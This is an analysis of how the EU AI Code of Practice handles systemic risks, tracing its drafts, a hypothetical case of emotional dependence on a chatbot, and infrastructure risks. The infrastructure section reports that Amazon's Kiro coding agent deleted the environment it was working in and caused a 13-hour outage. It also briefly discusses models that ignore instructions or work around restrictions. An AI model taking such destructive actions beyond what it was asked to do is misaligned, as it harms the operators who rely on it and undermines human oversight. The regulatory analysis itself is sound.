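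Once a signatory has identified a risk, nearly all the same commitments apply whether it is one of the four named risks or one found through the signatory's own search. The signatory develops scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers evidence, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It monitors the risk after release. It must decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate what the model can do. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must reduce it and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

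This is a lot of work for each risk. According to Appendix 3 of the Code (unofficial web edition; Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*), at least 20 business days of testing are appropriate for most risks and testing methods. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model for the risk, unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one or the signatory has searched properly and found nobody qualified. A company avoids all this work if it decides that a borderline risk is not systemic, so it has a commercial reason to decide that.

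The main formal difference between the four named risks and other identified risks is in Measure 4.1, which covers how signatories judge whether a risk is acceptable. For the four, signatories must define systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached. For cyber offence, a hypothetical tier could be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. If tests show that the model cannot do this, it has not reached that tier.

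For other risks, a signatory may use different criteria, but only if tiers are "not suitable" for the risk. This flexibility may produce a better assessment of a risk like discrimination. A model does not need a special skill to treat people unfairly, so capability tiers would measure the wrong thing. The difference in error rates between groups would be a more useful criterion.

Leaving a risk without tiers also means that the AI Office learns less in advance about how the risk may grow and how the company would respond. For each risk with tiers, the signatory's Framework must estimate when one of the company's models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and describe which safeguards the company would need at each tier. Both requirements depend on tiers, so they can't apply to a risk that has none.

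The Code does not set an acceptable level for any of the four named risks. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose how much risk they will accept, though they must set their criteria before deciding whether to release a model. Signatories must therefore assess the four risks, but they have considerable discretion over the outcome.

If a signatory decides that a risk is not systemic, the testing and acceptance commitments do not apply to it. Measure 7.3 still requires the signatory to describe, in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office, how it looked for risks of the five types and the results of that identification. The results arguably include the risks it rejected, but the measure does not expressly require a list of them with reasons. Signatories must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the AI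 Office on request, so the Office should be able to obtain the reasons for a rejection.

The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries of their reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on outside scrutiny.

Every signatory must assess the four named risks, regardless of its own view of them. This mandatory list is therefore narrower than the Act's definition of systemic risk, which the Code does not change. A risk outside the four is still systemic if it meets the definition in Article 3(65), and a signatory that wrongly decides otherwise has made a mistake about the law. According to the European Commission, the Code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones.

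### An invented example: emotional dependence on a chatbot

Suppose a company is about to release a new general-purpose model with a lifelike voice and a long memory. Its current chatbot has 30 million monthly users in the EU. Some talk to it for hours a day, withdraw from friends and become distressed when it is unavailable. The company has signed the Code and must decide whether harm to public mental health from emotional dependence is a systemic risk.

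The company, chatbot and test results below are invented, but the concern is real. In Germany, a third of people aged 15 to 22 use or have used AI as an emotional companion, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Wenn der neue Freund einem Konzern gehört* (2026). People use both general assistants such as ChatGPT and dedicated companion apps for this. ChatGPT reached 120 million monthly users in the EU by October 2025 (Agence Europe, 2026).

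The company first has to check whether one of the four named risks covers dependence. Harmful manipulation is the closest, since it includes influence through long conversations. But dependence can develop without anyone trying to distort what a large population believes or does. If it is a side effect of a friendly and attentive product, it probably does not count as "strategic" distortion. The company then has to consider dependence in the open search for other risks.

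The company can easily put the risk on its list, because Appendix 1.1 gives public mental health as an example. It then looks at sources of risk, such as the model's ability to persuade, its number of users and the vulnerability of the people it affects. The company also tests the model with simulated lonely users. The new model encourages them to rely on it in 6% of conversations, compared with 4% for a much weaker model from two years earlier.

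One group of employees concludes that the risk is systemic. They point out that the rate has risen by half, and that voice and memory are likely to make attachment stronger than the test shows. If one user in 500 suffers serious harm, that is 60,000 people, and health services and employers across the Union would face costs. Other companies will build companion apps on the model, so the harm can spread along the value chain. The risk also has several contributing characteristics, since it grows with capability and reach, and a long dependence may be hard to reverse.

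Another group argues from the same evidence that the risk is not systemic. People became attached to older chatbots too, and a difference of two percentage points in a simulation does not show that the risk is specific to the most advanced models. The figure of one in 500 is a guess, and no study has measured an effect on the Union market. They add that dependence comes from a product's design, including its persona and reminders, rather than from the underlying model.

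Their last argument is the weakest. The Code covers models rather than finished systems, but under its preamble, signatories are to consider how a model will foreseeably be built into software. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for the state legislature, attributes the harms of chatbots to both their underlying technology and their design features. The report also gives the second group some support on another point, because it finds that the risks arise with general, specialised and companion chatbots alike, which makes it harder to show that they are specific to the most advanced models.

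| Stage | Cyber offence | Dependence, judged systemic | Dependence, judged not systemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the risk | Skipped | Company lists it under public health | Company lists it under public health |
| Testing it against the essential characteristics | Skipped | Company finds all three | Company finds at least one missing |
| Scenarios, model tests and risk estimate | Required | Required | Not required |
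| Acceptance criteria | Capability tiers | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable | None |
| Must be acceptable before release | Yes | Yes | No separate decision |
| Model Report | Full results | Search process and full results | Search process, with less certainty about how much detail |

If the company accepts the first group's view, it may well decide that tiers are unsuitable, because dependence is not a capability. It could instead set a limit on the share of frequent users who show signs of serious distress, measured in a study that protects their privacy. It would then have to explain why staying under that limit makes the risk acceptable.

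Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, told Tech Policy Press that the Act's risk assessment duties address mental health concerns. The Future of Life Institute is more cautious, writing that systemic risks "may include" risks to public mental health. Under either view, a company could still consider the risk and decide that its own model does not pose it at a systemic level.

On these facts, the first group has the better case. The effect on the market is plausible at this scale, and the evidence on specificity weakly supports the group's view. The precautionary principle supports acting on it. But the second group's answer is not absurd, and the company could adopt it without first convincing anyone else.

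A negative answer would not be final. For its most capable models, a company normally has to send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, based on a full assessment that includes a new search. A serious incident may also be a reason to update the report sooner. Even if the company has rejected the risk, it must report serious harm to a person's mental health within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, and a death within 10 days. These reports are then evidence for the next search.

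Better evidence may take years, because dependence develops slowly. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider can test for a harm that may emerge only over time. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a separate law, the EU KIDS Act, to address part of the problem directly. Providers of AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence. This duty would cover only minors, but would apply whether or not the provider considered the risk systemic.

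## From six named risks to four: the drafts

The Code's four named risks and its open search for other risks developed over three drafts. Independent experts published these in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text followed in July 2025. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, including representatives of the member states, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

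The list of named risks shrank from six to four, but the rules for all other risks ended up stricter. Looking for those other risks was optional in the first draft, while the final Code requires signatories to do it.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| CBRN | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named, as "loss of human oversight" | Named | Named |
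| Automated AI research | Named | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Large-scale discrimination | Named | Named | Among the other risks | Among the other risks |
| Number of named risks | Six | Five | Four | Four |
| All other risks | Signatories "may identify" them | Signatories "commit to considering" them | Listed for "potential consideration" | Signatories must search for them |

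### November 2024: six risks without criteria

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that signatories would treat as systemic. The definitions were short and mostly broad. Cyber offence covered offensive skills such as finding vulnerabilities, and the attacks did not have to be large or sophisticated. Manipulation included disinformation, loss of trust in the media and even the "oversimplification of knowledge". Automated AI research was a separate entry because it could greatly speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable new models.

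Under the draft, signatories "may identify further systemic risks", with major accidents, mass surveillance and damage to the environment among the examples. The word "may" created no duty, so a signatory could have kept its commitments without looking beyond the six named risks. Under another measure, signatories were to specify the systemic risks "particularly relevant" to their model. A provider might have used those words to set aside one of the six, which the final Code does not allow.

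The drafters presented the list as unfinished. They asked readers what criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic, which risks to add first, and how to deal with AI-generated child abuse material and intimate images made without consent. They had therefore chosen six risks before publishing any test for choosing them. The draft described the "nature" of systemic risks with labels such as gradual or sudden and intentional or unintentional, but no label counted for or against treating a risk as systemic.

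### December 2024: five risks and the reasons for choosing them

The drafters received 354 responses to a survey on the first draft. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 19 December, moved automated AI research into a broader entry called loss of human oversight. The drafters did not explain the merger in their note on the changes. It changed more than the number of entries, because a model that greatly accelerated its developer's research while people still supervised it properly would fit the November entry better than the December one.

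They also narrowed some definitions. Cyber offence now covered only "large-scale sophisticated" attacks, a limit that remains in the final Code. Discrimination stayed on the list, but the entry excluded intentional misuse.

The drafters' main addition was an account of how they had chosen the five. Some of their criteria came from Article 3(65), such as whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Others concerned the way harm unfolds, for example how fast it spreads and whether anyone can reverse it, and these reappear in the final Code as contributing characteristics. The remaining three were practical:

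- **Coverage.** Major international frameworks recognise the risk. The drafters' examples were the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers, the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and work by the United Nations and the OECD.
- **Assessable by model providers.** Methods for assessing the risk exist or developers could reasonably create them, and a provider can apply them in a meaningful way to its own model. In some cases a provider might be able to assess a risk but not reduce it.
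- **Established practice.** Providers, scientists or others have already shown that aspects of the risk can be assessed.

Nothing in Article 3(65) corresponds to these three. A harm can be systemic in law even if no international body has discussed it and nobody knows how to test for it. The practical criteria make more sense as a way to choose compulsory assessments, since requiring companies to measure something that nobody can measure would create a lot of paperwork and do little for safety. But they favour risks that laboratories already study. Carey expected this kind of bias towards technical tests, at the expense of fundamental rights.

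The drafters' choice did not follow from the criteria alone either. Privacy seems to meet all three practical criteria, because international reports discuss it and researchers have measured how often models reveal personal data, but the drafters left it off the main list. They may have thought it was not specific enough to the most advanced models, but outsiders cannot check this because the draft contains no assessment of each candidate risk against the criteria.

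For risks off the main list, the drafters replaced "may" with "commit to considering". They sorted these risks into three groups: infrastructure and reliability, fundamental rights, and any other large-scale harm, such as harm to public health, democratic processes or the environment. They put child abuse material and intimate images in the fundamental rights group, which answered the question from November. A signatory would have had to consider all of these risks, but the commitment did not specify when that should lead to a full assessment.

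Torchio and Goodger (2025) write in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, that critics strongly objected to this hierarchy because they thought it contradicted Recital 110 and Article 3(65). Torchio and Goodger also write that the second draft made large-scale discrimination optional, but this is wrong, because discrimination was still one of the five. The hierarchy dated from the first draft, which separated the risks that signatories would treat as systemic from those they might add.

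### The AI Office's information box

The AI Office placed above the December list an information box that first gave the legal basis for having such a list in the Code. Under Article 56 of the Act, codes of practice are to cover the type and nature of systemic risks, and under Recital 116, the Code should help establish a taxonomy of them.

The AI Office then pointed out that systemic risk is a basic concept of the Act and has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code. The Office therefore suggested that some of the selection criteria and both lists of risks "might ultimately be better placed" in its own guidelines.

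A company that refuses to sign the voluntary Code, as Meta later did, can ignore a list in it, but guidelines would have shown how the Commission interprets the Act for every provider. They would also have made the Commission, rather than the independent experts, responsible for choosing the risks. The lists stayed in the Code. When the Commission described its planned guidance in March 2025, it mentioned the meaning of terms such as "provider" and "placing on the market" and other possible clarifications, but no list of systemic risks.

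### March 2025: discrimination leaves the list

Appendix 1.1 of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 11 March 2025, lists the same four risks as the final Code. The draft moved discrimination to Appendix 1.2, titled "Other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". There it became one example of a risk to fundamental rights, alongside risks to privacy and freedom of expression.

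The drafters explained in their notes that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also considered some of the dropped risks serious but better addressed by the Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act or the Digital Markets Act.

These reasons have different legal consequences. If a risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, it falls outside Article 3(65), and providers have no duty under Article 55 to assess it. If another law deals with the risk better, it may still be systemic, because the definition has no exception for harms that other laws cover. The provider would then have to assess it even though the Code did not name it. Discrimination was the only entry the drafters removed from the main list between December and March, and they did not specify which reason applied.

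The drafters also deleted the three practical criteria, explaining that such considerations might change and might depend on each signatory's situation. That is a reasonable objection to asking companies to apply the criteria, but the drafters had also used them to explain their own choice of risks. Deleting them left readers with less explanation of why these four risks were on the list and others were not.

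Being on the main list also began to matter more. The December draft would have required signatories to define risk tiers for every systemic risk they identified, including a tier at which the risk was unacceptable. The March draft made tiers mandatory only for the four listed risks, after stakeholders told the drafters that tiers might not suit others.

### Were the other risks now voluntary?

On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Fortune (2025) published their letter in full. Seven signatories were current or former members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the Greens, including Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, who signed first. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had represented the member states' governments during Spain's presidency of the Council.

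They complained that risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", which they had never intended. They imagined providers of influential models adopting more extreme political positions, making election manipulation easier or restricting access to information. This could disrupt Europe's economy and democracy, especially as more businesses and people came to rely on the models. They asked Virkkunen to reject any code that failed to protect against such risks.

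The word "voluntary" did not quite fit the measure on choosing risks. Signatories had to select the four, and the wording "shall additionally select" also required them to select any other systemic risk that was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities and that the model could reasonably be foreseen to pose.

In practice the duty was weak. Signatories would consult the list in Appendix 1.2 only "as appropriate", and they did not have to list candidate risks and examine each one. The duty also applied only if the model *will* pose the risk, which is harder to establish than that it could. The drafters' notes referred to additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The negotiators overstated what the measure allowed, but their description was close to how the drafters expected it to work.

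The negotiators also argued that the drafters had confused which models the rules cover with what the providers of those models must assess. In their view, capabilities matter in deciding which models are covered, but providers must then assess every systemic risk, with no further filter for capability or severity. They pointed to the Digital Services Act, under which a platform must assess its systemic risks once the law classifies it as very large.

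This is how Hacker and colleagues think the Act should have worked. But the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" are in the Act's definition of systemic risk, not just in its rules on which models to cover. The drafters did not invent the second filter, because the negotiators had already agreed to it, whatever they meant by it. A letter written after the Act became law does not change the Act's wording.

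Civil-society groups made similar complaints. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, noted that the Act's definition expressly includes fundamental rights and that Recital 110 mentions bias and privacy. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticises the drafters for including none of these risks in the main list. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which took part in three of the four working groups, warned in a statement that the draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

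In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil-society participants warned that outside assessors would, under the draft, examine only the systemic risks that the provider had itself identified, and so would miss any that it had overlooked. They were also concerned about later technical standards. The preamble to the third draft describes the Code as a possible bridge to a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that gives those who follow it a presumption of conformity. The groups feared that a code that included rights risks only for information would be a poor model for such a standard, because it would not show where an investigation should start.

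The groups also accused the drafters of departing from international consensus, citing the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. The citation was effective because in December the drafters had used its interim version as an example of the recognition a risk should have. But recognition was only one of several criteria, and a risk can appear in an international report without being specific to the most advanced models.

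### Were the four the right ones?

Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, thought the main list was still too long. Its *EU AI Act* (2025), published two days after the third draft, accepted cyber offence as concrete and measurable but asked the drafters to move CBRN, loss of control and manipulation to Appendix 1.2, at least until a review two years later. Cyber offence would then have been the only compulsory risk, and the other three would have joined the list that the parliamentarians considered voluntary.

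The company had a separate objection to each of the three:

- On CBRN, it cited a study of biological risks which found that the language models and biological design tools of the time posed no immediate risk.
- On harmful manipulation, it saw no convincing evidence that the best models played a major role in problems such as misinformation on online platforms. It also objected that developers could decide for themselves what "harmful" and "manipulation" meant, although their commercial interests might conflict with public health.
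- It called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, and discounted the supporting research because most of it came from companies that benefit when their models seem powerful.

Hugging Face argued that without an established scientific method, no developer could prove that it had assessed these risks properly. It said large companies could still produce results that looked relevant, but smaller and more open developers could not because they depend on shared methods. The drafters expected the rules to affect only 5 to 15 companies, but Hugging Face doubted this because small teams were increasingly building very capable systems.

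The worry about cost is fair, but the third draft partly addressed it. If a simple but rigorous test conclusively ruled out some level of a risk, the signatory did not need more sophisticated tests for that level. A small developer whose model plainly lacked a dangerous skill could therefore have stopped testing early. This rule helps most with CBRN, where testers can check whether a model knows how to do something, and less with manipulation, where no simple test would settle the question.

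The argument from current evidence is weaker. The drafters were writing for models released in 2025 and afterwards, so a finding that existing models gave little help with biological weapons could not establish that the same would be true of later ones. Two years would also have been a long time to wait for a review in a field that moves this quickly. If the science was too immature for three of the four risks, it was at least as immature for many of the risks that civil-society groups wanted to add.

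Hugging Face and the civil-society groups thus wanted opposite changes to the list, and the drafters' December criteria help to explain why. The groups relied on a form of international recognition. Hugging Face relied on something close to established practice when it complained that nobody had shown how to assess three of the risks. The drafters had removed both criteria from the text by then.

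### Pressure from industry

The large developers also wanted weaker rules. Torchio and Goodger recount that companies, especially foreign ones, strongly opposed strict measures on copyright and risk and repeatedly suggested they might not sign the code. Representatives of the US administration supported them. Torchio and Goodger also cite an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, which found that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission and to dedicated workshops.

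Benifei told Fortune that the political climate may have contributed to the weakening of the draft. That is possible, but the public evidence does not establish that it affected the list of risks. The drafters disclosed their workshops for providers in the opening statements of their drafts. They also held working-group meetings that were open to civil society and received hundreds of written responses, including 336 on the second draft, according to the European Commission. The workshops gave companies a chance to influence the list, but that does not show that discrimination would have stayed on it otherwise, particularly as the drafters had a legal argument for removing it.

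The drafters had defended their approach in the March notes, writing that the risks in Appendix 1.2 were important and that signatories would have to document in the Model Report how they selected systemic risks. They argued that a short compulsory list with room for additions would avoid "locking in an inappropriately small set" of risks while the science was uncertain. This addressed the criticism that the Code would become outdated more than it addressed the concerns of the parliamentarians, who were less worried about unforeseen risks than about those legislators had already written into Recital 110.

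### July 2025: a wider search and a stricter test

The final Code, from July, kept the same four risks but changed some of the definitions, and those of loss of control and manipulation became broader in some respects. In the March draft, loss of control covered only cases that might lead to large-scale threats to safety or security, or to other systemic risks, a limit the July definition does not have. Manipulation had required a distortion that made people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, with significant harm on a large scale likely to follow. The July definition also covers distorted beliefs and does not require a particular decision to result.

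In a larger change, which affected all the other risks, the drafters dropped the heading about "potential consideration" and replaced the weak duty in the March draft with the open search, which starts with risks that *could* stem from the model. They also added public mental health and concentration of power as examples, neither of which was in the March list, and expanded the Code's list of dangerous capabilities to include those that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". They did not restore surveillance or the loss of human agency by name, though they had mentioned both in 2024.

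At the same time, the test for deciding whether a listed risk is systemic became stricter. In March, "significant impact" meant that the harm could have large-scale negative effects, and the drafters' list of considerations did not mention the Union market. The final Code makes an effect on the Union market an essential characteristic, along with the ability to spread across the value chain. Both conditions were already in Article 3(65), which the second and third drafts quoted, but the final Code lists them as separate items for signatories to consider when they examine a risk.

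Suppose a provider suspects that its model might reveal users' medical details. Under the March draft, it could have left the risk unrecorded unless the problem was reasonably foreseeable. Under the final Code, it would find it hard to leave the risk off its list, since privacy is one of the examples. But the final Code also gives it a clearer ground for rejecting the risk afterwards, because it could argue that a leak of medical details, however distressing, would have no significant effect on the Union market.

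Appendix 1.4 of the final text still singles out the four risks, so Torchio and Goodger overstated the change when they welcomed the text for no longer distinguishing between systemic risks. They are right, though, that signatories now have to examine other risks systematically.

The reasons for these last changes are harder to trace than those for the earlier ones. The drafts came with notes on what the drafters had changed and why, but the final Code did not. In their closing statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs referred to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without connecting either to the list of risks. According to Torchio and Goodger, experts who took part in the working groups also complained that the Commission had become less open in the final months.

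Benifei's reaction to the Code was milder than his letter. He and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired the European Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the Code as a "compromise" and a necessary first layer of protection, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. They were still concerned about how companies and the Commission would put it into practice.

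## Critical infrastructure and major accidents

In the Code's four named risks, critical infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies appears only as a possible target of cyber-attacks, and accidents appear only in the CBRN definition. Recital 110 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online copy, mentions major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and models' capacity to control physical systems, without limiting these to attacks or CBRN.

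A general-purpose model could contribute to a long power cut in at least three ways. An attacker could use it to break into the grid's computers. The model could make a mistake while running software or equipment for the grid operator. Or a model that many operators rely on could fail, disrupting them all at once. Every signatory must assess the risk from attackers. The open search for other systemic risks covers mistakes and shared failures, unless people have lost control of the model.

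### Attacks: the PHP flaws of October 2026

Nearly 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that would let an attacker take over a web server without a password (Sabin, 2026, *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*).

According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, an outside audit pointed to one of the flaws in 2024, but work on a fix stalled because nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code on a server and every possible fix threatened to break other software. Then the security firm Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both flaws, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. The researchers turned the old bug into working attacks in just two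 weeks, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Calif reported the flaws on 11 August, and the maintainers took another ten weeks to prepare and release the fixes.

This history is useful evidence that the risk is specific to the most advanced models, as Article 3(65) requires. Experts knew about the same weakness in 2024 but saw no way to exploit it, while a team with a 2026 model found one. The comparison is not controlled, however, because the maintainers were mainly debating how to repair the weakness and Calif was trying to attack it.

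Rumours about the flaws spread, Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and the maintainers brought their announcement forward by a day. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and millions by the next day. One security researcher said his team had built a working attack in less than a day. But the vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, said the flaws had turned out harder to exploit than the agency had expected, and German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not yet seen an attack succeed.

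Most of the disruption came from defenders, who took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. One researcher warned, "With AI, exploitation may happen instantly, on a large scale" (Stanciuc (2026), *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws*). The Netherlands took DigiD, the login for its public services, offline (MoveTheNeedle.news, *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026)). In Belgium, the websites of the finance ministry, two city councils and two Antwerp hospitals were still down the next morning (The Brussels Times, *Major Belgian websites still offline after critical PHP flaw* (2026)). Japanese banks and airlines also took services offline.

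By 29 October the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks (Greig, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, 2026). Another firm, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign against servers linked to the US government. The attacker combined the PHP flaws with others and took full control of 25 servers, with help from AI (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*, 2026). Attackers also reached password data at a European government body and left signs that they had used AI agents (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity*, 2026). Even so, Whittaker judges in *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) that defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

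The Code's definition of cyber offence fits this case well, since its examples include finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. Taking over 25 servers is hardly a large-scale attack, but a signatory has to assess what its model could enable, and one analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. Greig cites an estimate from the security group Cisco Talos that around half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a fix.

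Signatories must also estimate how severe the harm would be. Counting only successful break-ins would understate it. Most of the harm from October's flaws in Europe came from public services closing because an attack seemed likely. A model that makes such attacks easy can therefore disrupt infrastructure even when the defence works.

### Malfunctions: an outage at Amazon

In December 2025 an AI agent disrupted a service without any attacker. Engineers at Amazon's cloud business had allowed Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, to change a system. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro deleted the environment it was working in to rebuild it, which led to a 13-hour interruption. The interruption affected a tool that customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China.

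Amazon disputed the explanation and blamed user error, because an engineer had broader access than intended. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Both explanations can be right, because the harm that day required both the excessive permissions and Kiro's decision to delete.

A spending tool is not critical infrastructure, and the outage was far from a systemic risk. But an agent with similar access to the software of a hospital or a grid operator could do the same kind of damage there. Samwald and colleagues' list of possible sources of systemic risk includes unreliable performance, access to critical infrastructure, and the use of a model for work that does not suit it. A signatory therefore has good reason to put such accidents on its list of candidate risks, and then has to decide whether they are systemic.

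The requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is hard to apply here, as it is with hallucinations, because better models usually make fewer mistakes on any given task. But people also give better models longer tasks, more access and less supervision, so one mistake can do more damage. Nobody would have let a chatbot from 2022 rebuild a live system alone. The risk is specific to advanced models in the sense that only they are good enough for people to trust with this work. If a provider sells its model for exactly this kind of work, it has only a weak argument that trust is its customers' decision rather than a capability of the model.

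Some malfunctions may also count as loss of control. If a model regularly ignored instructions or worked around restrictions, its provider would struggle to argue that people could still "reliably direct" it, in the definition's words. A single bad decision by an agent with too much access, as in the Kiro case, is better described as a mistake, and nothing in that case suggests that Amazon's engineers had lost the ability to stop the agent.

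### When many services share a model

A mistake by one agent usually stays within one company, but if many companies build their tools on the same model, a flaw in that model can affect all of them at once.

Suppose ten electricity companies each use an AI tool that has a 1% chance of failing badly in any year. If the tools run on unrelated models and fail independently, the chance that two or more companies have a failure in the same year is about 0.4%, and the chance that all ten do is practically zero. If all ten tools run on one model and the failure comes from a flaw in that model, there is a 1% chance each year that all ten fail together. Both cases average one company failure every ten years. But when all ten fail together, no company can get help from a neighbour that is working normally.

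October's events illustrate this dependence, although PHP is ordinary software and not an AI model. Ministries, hospitals, banks and airlines closed services within hours of each other because they all used PHP. MoveTheNeedle.news notes that a website can be vulnerable through the software it runs on even when its own code is sound.

Each website owner had to install the PHP fix, but a provider that runs a shared model on its own servers can withdraw a faulty version for all its customers at once. This central control also means that a routine update can introduce a fault for all of them. If customers run their own copies of a downloadable model, the provider cannot withdraw the faulty version.

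Some shared failures are more likely than others to count as systemic. A server outage at a provider may do great harm, but any cloud service can have one, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. A new model version that makes the same wrong decision in every control room is a better candidate, and it also clearly meets the value-chain condition.

The December 2024 draft included single points of failure among the risks outside its main list. The final Code refers only to "critical sectors or infrastructure", which is more general. Signatories can still identify this kind of risk by considering the number of business users, which the Code lists as a possible source of risk, or the risk's potential to set off chain reactions.

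### Reporting harm that nobody assessed

Providers must report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, whether or not they had identified the risk. The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) of the Act includes malfunctions and indirect causes. Under Commitment 9 of the Code, a signatory must report such a disruption within two days of learning that its model was involved. It must also report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was a cause.

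Signatories have two days to report damage to critical infrastructure, the shortest deadline in the Code. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and longer for a death. The Code thus treats damage to infrastructure as the most urgent kind of incident, but it requires signatories to assess it in advance only when it comes from one of the four named risks.

| Cause of the disruption | Assessment before release | Report if the disruption is serious and irreversible |
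|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses the model | Always, under cyber offence | Within two days |
| The model or an agent malfunctions | If the signatory judges the risk systemic, or as part of loss of control | Within two days |
| Many services fail because they share the model | If the signatory judges the risk systemic, or as part of loss of control | Within two days |

A signatory could therefore decide that accidents are not a systemic risk, run no tests for them, and later have to report one within two days. The mistake would not breach the Code if the signatory had looked for systemic risks properly and in good faith. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the planned response. A later report must also explain the root cause, including which of the model's outputs led to the incident. This will be harder for a signatory that has never studied how its model fails in such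 settings. The final report is due within 60 days of the signatory resolving the incident.

The duty to report also has a gap, because it covers disruption to critical infrastructure only if the disruption is "irreversible". Most outages end. Amazon restored its spending tool, and Europe's ministries put their websites back online. Even a two-day blackout is reversible in the sense that the power returns. If people died during the blackout, the provider would have to report the deaths, but under the longer deadline. If a long outage killed nobody and caused no serious damage to health or property, the provider might not have to report it at all.

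A provider also has to know that its model was involved. The provider can check its records if the model was running as an agent on the provider's own servers. But if attackers have downloaded an openly published model and run it themselves, the provider may learn about it only from the news or not at all. For this reason, the Code asks signatories to look at police reports, media coverage and incident databases.

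### Should providers have to assess accidents?

The best argument for leaving accidents off the mandatory list is that they depend heavily on what a customer builds. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know which valve or switch an agent will control, how fast a person could step in, or what happens if the software stops. A grid operator knows these things and can limit the agent's permissions, require approval for dangerous steps and keep a manual backup. Amazon's explanation of its outage supports this view, since tighter access controls would have prevented the outage. The Code's preamble also notes that other EU laws complement the Code.

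Several of those laws deal with infrastructure. The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires operators in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage risks to their computer systems, including risks from suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act sets stricter rules for banks, which must consider how much they depend on a single technology supplier.

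These laws address the risk of an accident at one site well, but they are weaker against a failure that affects many companies at once. In the example of the ten electricity companies, each company may reasonably accept a 1% risk in its own tool, but its own assessment cannot show that the other nine would fail on the same day. The model's provider knows roughly how many customers it has in each sector, can test a new version before all of them receive it, and can introduce it gradually. Banking supervisors have some power to examine risks across the whole sector, because they can oversee the most important technology suppliers directly, but most other sectors have no equivalent.

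The high-risk rules also do not cover agents like Kiro, because a coding agent that maintains an operator's software is not normally a safety component, even if a mistake in that software could stop the service. Those rules have also been postponed to December 2027, so a signatory that relies on them to address accidents is relying on requirements that nobody has to meet yet.

There is therefore little reason to make every provider assess every possible accident, but strong reason to assess shared failures. A provider whose model runs in many hospitals or control rooms should consider shared failures as a candidate risk in the open search, and should find them hard to reject. It could test how often the model takes destructive steps that nobody asked for and set a maximum rate before release, with a lower maximum for versions sold to infrastructure operators.

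## Self-replication and models that train other models

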